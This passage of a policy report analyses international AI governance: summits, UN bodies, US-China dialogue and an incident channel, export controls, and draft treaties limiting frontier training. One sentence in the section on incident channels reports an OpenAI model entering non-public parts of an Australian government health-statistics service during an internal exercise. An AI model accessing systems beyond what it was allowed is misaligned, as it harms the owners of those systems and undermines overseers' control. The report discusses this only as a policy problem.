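| REAIM, the summits on responsible military AI | Governments invited by the hosts | Each government decides whether to endorse | Non-binding principles |
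| World AI Cooperation Organization | Open to all countries, under China's proposal of July 2025 | Not specified in the proposal | A planned headquarters in Shanghai |

The first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England, produced the widest agreement on the dangers of AI. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a broader statement, but the United States and Britain refused for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government wanted more practical detail on governance and more attention to national security. A year later in New Delhi, almost 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary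 cooperation.

The summits on military AI have lost support. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first REAIM text in The Hague in 2023. The hosts had left Russia out because of its invasion of Ukraine. China attended the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, but did not endorse its text. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments at the third summit, in Spain, signed its text. The United States and China did not. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitate to sign. The Dutch defence minister described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while rivals do not.

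The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote in August 2025. The following February, it approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's authority. Both bodies may deal only with civilian AI.

The Council of Europe's treaty is the only binding text in the table, but it doesn't cover national defence and lets parties exempt national security work. The United States wanted flexibility over private companies, and the final text lets each party apply the treaty's principles to them or deal with them in some other way. China and Russia did not take part in the negotiations.

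Unlike in the talks on autonomous weapons, a single government can't veto most of these texts, but it can refuse to sign them. Organisers who want that government to sign again then have a reason to ask for less, which may help explain why the United States signed in New Delhi after refusing in Paris.

### Forum shopping or a division of labour?

Several forums can be useful if each does a different job. The UN bodies handle civilian AI and REAIM handles military AI, whereas the two UN cyber groups created in 2018 covered the same subject. Governments have also moved work between forums without trying to avoid a veto. In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, took military AI to the General Assembly, where every country has a vote. Only Russia and North Korea voted against their resolution.

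The two leading AI powers have been more selective. China declined to endorse the Seoul military text in September 2024, but two months later Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden jointly affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In February 2026, the United States declined to endorse the Spanish text, which affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons. In November, it presented an understanding with China on human involvement as a major achievement. A government that accepts an idea in one forum after refusing to endorse it in another may be objecting to the forum as much as to the idea. The comparison is imperfect because the REAIM texts also contained other commitments, such as testing and risk assessment.

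American officials have been open about this preference. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States had also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

Washington does make AI agreements with groups it chooses. China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" circles when a reporter asked in November about a new American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). The body China has proposed would be open to everyone, but basing it in Shanghai would give Beijing more influence than it has in a forum led by Western governments.

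For most countries, the forums therefore divide the work reasonably, while the United States and China are also forum shopping. The larger problem is that no forum has a mandate to negotiate limits on the most capable models. A government that wanted such limits would first have to persuade others to create one.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Biden administration officials met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but no second round followed under Biden. The current talks grew out of trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026, delegations led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a channel for AI concerns in New York, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026).

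*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described this meeting as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. So the two countries had already held one session when Trump and Xi formally announced the dialogue at the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week.

The two governments gave slightly different accounts of what their leaders had agreed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promised another exchange "by November", while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would be "in November". The *Fact Sheet* called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while *Urgent* called them a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new name. When asked about this, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording,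 according to Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026).

Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, so a warning channel for "super intelligence incidents" might seem to exclude accidents involving ordinary models. Neither government appears to intend that, but neither has defined the term publicly.

Describing the American aims in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that China's public summary did not list these subjects.

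Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the decision to start an attack.

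The Chinese account is much less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention military decisions. The Shenzhen understanding may be real, but the public evidence for its military part comes from one side, whereas both governments published the nuclear weapons pledge in 2024. The Shenzhen understanding also emerged in the same week that governments in Geneva could agree only to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons.

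| Subject | What American officials say | What Chinese officials say | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | It covers the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" | It covers the risks and benefits of AI | Who attends, how often, and whether it can negotiate rules |
| Incident channel | Each side can quickly warn the other of a serious incident | The two sides will have a channel for AI-related incidents | What counts as serious, who answers, and what happens next |
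| Testing | The two sides expect to exchange good practices | Not in the public summary | What information they would share |
| Military use | Humans must be involved in major military decisions | AI must remain under human control | What "major" and "involved" mean, and how anyone would check |

Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed how to define them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This was a slight change from September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

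It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said in September that officials would meet again in Shenzhen, but two days before the summit the governments had not announced a separate date. Neither Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting nor Bessent's later remarks to CNBC mentions a session of the dialogue. The leaders' conversation may have replaced it. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

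### What an incident channel would need

Journalists have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. That hotline was working ten weeks after the two governments agreed to it in June 1963. Their agreement specified the cable route and the equipment, and each government promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader. American and Chinese officials have published no such details about their channel.

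The hotline agreement did not define which events required a message, either. The two governments settled part of that question in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. A channel can therefore be useful before its rules are complete. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly argues that the United States and China need a habit of talking before a crisis.

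AI incidents are harder to define than nuclear explosions. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It isn't obvious that Washington would have needed to tell Beijing about an American model's intrusion into a third country's computers. If the computers had been Chinese, Chinese officials might have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack. Christopher LaRoche warns of this kind of misreading in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to a summary in EconoTimes.

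Such an intrusion would also concern the two armed forces, which hold their own talks on crisis communication. Their working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) does not say that the group discussed AI. The governments have not explained how a warning would pass between the officials who run the AI channel and the commanders who might have to decide whether an attack was under way.

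### How fast AI moves while governments talk

METR, the non-profit that assessed Anthropic's research, estimates the length of software tasks that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. These estimates are one way to compare the speed of AI progress with the speed of diplomacy.

| Diplomatic interval | What governments achieved | What happened in AI |
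|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to September 2026: 28 months between the Geneva and New York meetings | A second round of US-China talks and a planned incident channel | METR's task length for leading models rose from under ten minutes in May 2024 to more than ten hours in February 2026 |
| September 2024 to July 2026: 22 months from the UN's decision in principle to the date set for the first Global Dialogue | A scientific panel and a yearly meeting | In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
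| February 2025 to February 2026: 12 months from the Paris summit to the New Delhi summit | A declaration based on voluntary cooperation | METR's task length rose from about one hour to more than ten |

In March 2025 METR found that the length of software tasks that AI models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months more recently. Over 22 months, that length would grow about 9-fold at the slower rate and 45-fold at the faster one. The estimates for the newest models are very uncertain, and software tasks are only part of what a model can do. But even at the slower rate, a technical rule based on the models that existed when talks began would quickly go out of date.

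This gap affects some agreements more than others. Negotiators who tried to list dangerous abilities would probably have to revise the list before they finished it. They would have less trouble with a duty to report serious incidents, which could stay the same as models changed. The ban on biological weapons similarly still covers new organisms because it is based on the purpose they are used for.

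Diplomacy is also slow partly by choice. Governments wrote the landmine treaty in fourteen months, and Trump and Xi announced the incident channel less than a week after their officials discussed it in New York. The two leaders could move that fast because the announcement required almost no concessions and left the difficult details for later. The 28-month gap between the two AI meetings included a change of American government and a trade war, obstacles that faster procedures would not have removed.

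### When private companies build the technology

The US government owned the country's atomic plants in 1946, but private companies build the most capable AI models. A government that promised to limit AI training would first need a law giving it the power to make those companies comply, and the companies would have time and money to lobby against that law.

Even the incident channel depends on companies, because the US government can't warn China about an accident that an American developer hasn't reported. California's AI safety law of 2025 gave large developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, and 24 hours if there was imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those reports go to the state or another suitable authority, not to the officials who would run a channel with China. A 15-day delay would also be far too long if another country thought it was under attack.

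Private ownership has some advantages for diplomacy. Companies publish research and sell access to their models, so rival governments know more about AI than they knew about atomic bombs in the 1940s. Companies can also make promises across borders before their governments do. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 developers, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. They also promised to hold back a model if they could not keep those risks acceptable, though no international body enforces these promises.

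Private development of AI probably makes it harder to agree on binding limits but easier to agree on modest exchanges of information. AI companies do not yet have the commercial incentive that led chemical companies to support inspections, since no agreement offers its members better access to customers or chips.

### Chip controls as an alternative to agreement

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Unlike a treaty, these controls don't require China's consent. They resemble General Groves's attempt to buy up the world's uranium, but advanced chips are easier to control because only a few companies can make them.

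The controls had an important gap because a Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre abroad without importing a chip. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced new restrictions that also covered this remote access. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

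Bessent said the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was still the H200, which Reuters describes as second-tier. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own supply, and that China was "probably many years behind". If he is right, the export controls have given the United States a substantial lead. But expecting a long lead may make Washington less willing to bargain, as it did in 1946.

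The controls could help an agreement in two ways. The United States could offer to relax some of them in return for Chinese limits, although Bessent has called the chip restrictions necessary and said the military understanding was separate from competition. The remote-access rule may also lead data-centre operators to keep better records of who uses their chips, and inspectors would need similar records to check a cap on training runs.

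For now, the controls probably hurt the chances of an agreement more than they help. They let the United States slow China without accepting limits itself, and they give China a reason to treat American safety proposals as another attempt to hold it back. They also encourage China to make its own chips, which foreign inspectors would find harder to track than chips bought abroad.

Each side's objections would depend on the type of limit. If negotiators capped each country's total chips in proportion to its current stock, China could object, as Japan did to the naval ratios. An equal cap on the largest training runs would restrain the United States first, because its companies have more chips to use on a single model. China might find that cap easier to accept, but American officials would have to give up some of the advantage their export controls are meant to protect.

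## Proposed AI agreements and how they answer past failures

Governments have not begun to negotiate limits on frontier AI, so the most detailed designs come from researchers and campaigners. One is a full draft treaty that would stop companies from training more capable models. Another focuses on how such a treaty should end, and a third would revive the international agency of 1946. The most modest designs would only provide for accident warnings or limit one military use.

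### The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a complete treaty, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The institute is an American non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone if companies build it with today's methods. The treaty would hold back the development of superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers could make it safe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

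The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could add members later. Every council decision would need both countries' consent. A technical body would run the system day to day. In an emergency, its director could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

The main limits count the arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

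- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used about three times that.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Developers could not use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
- Within 120 days, governments would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored sites.

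The treaty would also ban some research, because better methods let developers do more with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years. An unmonitored group of 16 chips could then train it in about a week. The treaty would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on faster AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations.

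| Past failure | The draft's answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No inspectors (biological weapons) | Continuous monitoring of declared data centres | Secret research by small teams |
| Displacement (cruisers) | Limits on further training and on research, as well as on new models | Work done by models that already exist |
| Too many vetoes (autonomous weapons) | Only two countries decide | Each can still block the other |
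| Little cost to staying outside (landmines) | Members stop selling AI chips to non-members | A country that makes its own chips |
| Weak response to violations (cyber norms) | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes | The risk of war between nuclear powers |

The veto is the draft's most serious weakness. Inspecting a suspected secret site would require the consent of the whole council, so China and the United States could each refuse inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused government has no right to refuse. Each country could also block the council from finding it guilty of a violation.

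A government that suspected the other of cheating could still use its own spies and satellites. The draft would also let it act alone as a last resort, by cyberattack or even by bombing a data centre. Other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression, but neither China nor the United States seems likely to keep that promise after an attack on its own soil.

The draft is also becoming outdated. Scher and colleagues assumed that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI research, so the treaty mostly limits training and leaves people free to use existing models. They warned that if AI could automate much of its own development, governments would have to control its use as well, with more invasive monitoring. METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic suggests this point may be close.

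### Deciding when the limits should end

None of the treaties Finke surveyed sets criteria for ending the whole treaty, so his July 2026 paper considers how governments could decide when to raise a limit on AI training. He judges each possible condition for raising it by how accurately it tracks the danger, how easily governments could verify it, how much freedom it leaves them, and whether earlier treaties have used something similar.

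If limits on AI expire on a set date, governments can easily verify when they end, but AI may be no safer by then. Governments could instead lift the limits after a period without AI accidents. However, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident, and a good record with old models is weak evidence that new ones are safe. Progress in safety research is a more accurate test, but governments would have to agree on how much progress was enough, and they might not accept an expert council's verdict.

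Finke therefore recommends setting the limits first and the conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Unlike New START, the agreement would make an organisation responsible for preparing the next stage, but a government that wanted to escape the limits could still wait five years and refuse an extension.

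Finke and the draft treaty also differ on withdrawal. Finke proposes four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members could withdraw in time to respond before it caught up. The draft requires twelve months' notice, and a departing country would have to surrender or disable its large groups of chips before leaving.

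The rule is harsh for a good reason. By the draft's figures, 100,000 H100 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours, so a country that left with its data centres intact could exceed the limit on the first day. But a government that feared being trapped might never join, and nobody could make the United States or China hand over its chips without risking a war. Finke's terms would be easier to accept but would offer much less protection against breakout.

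### A Baruch Plan for AI

Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist, convened the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in July 2024. The Trustless Computing Association's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* calls for a "global federal intergovernmental organization" strong enough to manage AI's risks and benefits. According to a later fundraising appeal by Guerreschi, the coalition has ten member organisations, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has separately called the Baruch Plan "an important avenue to explore".

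As in 1946, the attraction is that inspectors would not have to judge each country's intentions. But the coalition's appeals describe goals rather than treaty clauses, so they do not settle who would give up what first, the question that divided Baruch and Gromyko. They also do not explain how the new organisation would take over the work of private companies.

Guerreschi's ideas about how to reach a treaty have changed. *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, from May 2024, suggested that governments write the treaty in a constituent assembly, a conference that meets to found a new institution. In a later appeal, he argues that everything depends on Trump and Xi, and describes a campaign to persuade about a dozen people who might influence Trump. The second approach is more realistic about power, but it gives other countries less reason to regard the result as theirs.

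Zaidi and Dafoe conclude from the 1940s that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. Guerreschi cites polling in which 77% of American voters supported a strong AI treaty. But broad support was not enough for the Baruch Plan, which also needed the Soviet Union's agreement.

### Warnings and single-use limits

The planned US-China channel for AI incidents avoids most causes of past failures because it requires very little of either country. Neither has to admit inspectors or give up a weapon, and no third country can block it. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. But a government could still conceal an accident, and the channel would not slow the race for better models.

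Notification agreements can last. In 1988 Washington and Moscow agreed to notify each other before launching long-range missiles, and when Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending those notices. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI: the United States and China would tell each other before starting very large training runs.

They also suggest a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Such a promise is narrower than the UN norm of 2015 and would be even harder to enforce, because investigators would have to establish both who was responsible for an attack and that the attackers had used AI. The promise Xi and Biden made in 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is no easier to verify, but both governments have a strong interest of their own in keeping it.

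### A worked example of sequencing

Scher and colleagues sketch a staged route from today's talks to their full treaty. They call this route a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation, and they do not match the countries' concessions at every stage. The table matches concessions for a more modest aim, a short pause in the largest training runs.

| Step | The United States gives | China gives | If either stops here |
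|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists | Locations and chip counts of ten large data centres | The same | Each knows about ten sites, many of them already visible to satellites |
| 2. Visits | Access to three listed sites of China's choice | Access to three listed sites of America's choice | Each has checked part of the other's list, and both can train as before |
| 3. Notices | Two weeks' warning of every very large training run | The same | The warnings end, and neither country has slowed down |
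| 4. Trade | Export licences for one batch of chips, for use at monitored sites | Cameras and chip counts at one chip factory | China keeps the chips, and the United States keeps what it has learned |
| 5. Pause | No training run above an agreed size for two months | The same | Both can resume at once |

In the first three steps, the two countries exchange the same kind of thing, unlike in the American plan of 1946. In the fourth, they exchange different things because they want different things, so the batch of chips should be small enough that neither country would gain much by taking what it is owed and then leaving the agreement.

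Like any equal cap, the pause would set the United States back more than China, whose companies could keep catching up below the limit. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months, so a two-month pause would shorten it by at most about two months. To renew the pause, China might have to offer more, such as access to a second factory.

If countries exchanged equivalent lists of data centres, the American list would reveal less new information, since American companies already announce many of their largest sites. A list could also help a rival choose targets, as a survey of Soviet mines could have in the 1940s. Scher and colleagues warn, however, that registering chips in stages would give governments more time to hide some of them.

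### A comprehensive treaty or small steps

Supporters of a broad ban think there is no time for a gradual approach. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a limit set too late may be useless. Delay also lets chips spread to more places.

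Fujimoto and Benz, by contrast, suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control because governments are still working out what they want from military AI. For now, they see confidence-building measures as more promising. ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti leads, proposed a middle course in its essay *Cold War to Code War* (2024). It suggested building trust through measures such as outside audits before creating a more ambitious international body, much as the missile limits of 1972 prepared the way for later cuts.

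Critics of a broad ban say that governments could not enforce it. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. By their figures, 1,000 hidden chips could reach the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days and exceed it about thirtyfold in a year. They reply that the ban would still stop the largest projects, which need far more chips and staff, and that few people have the skills to do frontier research. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. This reply is convincing for the biggest training runs but not for research, since a few people working on a new method would leave little for inspectors to find.

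A ban might also entrench the countries and companies that lead today. The two council members could amend the draft treaty for everyone else, and companies could keep selling models trained before the limit while newcomers could not legally train equivalent ones. Scher and colleagues respond that the council could add members, and that an unrestricted race might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That risk is a reason to prefer the treaty to a race, but it doesn't justify giving two countries permanent control of the treaty.

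*AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, offers a different remedy in a scenario where governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up. Publication would ease the transparency-security trade-off, because inspectors would have fewer secrets to expose. But it would give a hidden project the methods that Scher and colleagues want to suppress. The scenario relies instead on "mutually assured compute destruction", a form of deterrence that threatens computing capacity.

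One objection to small steps is that they will come too late. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 but did not agree on missile limits until 1972, and governments may not have nine years to act on AI. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency required practical solutions. One reply, which Kelly and colleagues make, is that governments should get into the habit of talking before the first crisis. A comprehensive treaty may also take longer than its supporters hope, and small steps are the only ones the two governments have so far agreed to take.

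The two camps are closer than this suggests, because the draft treaty's staged route also starts with declarations, communication channels and research on verification. They disagree mainly about whether governments should stop the largest training runs before learning to check on each other. The history of arms control supports checking first, but it includes no weapon that improved as fast as AI. The most useful small steps would therefore be those that make a larger treaty quicker to put in place, such as registering chips and testing inspection equipment. Having a draft ready would also help, since leaders frightened by an accident might want a treaty and have only weeks to write one.
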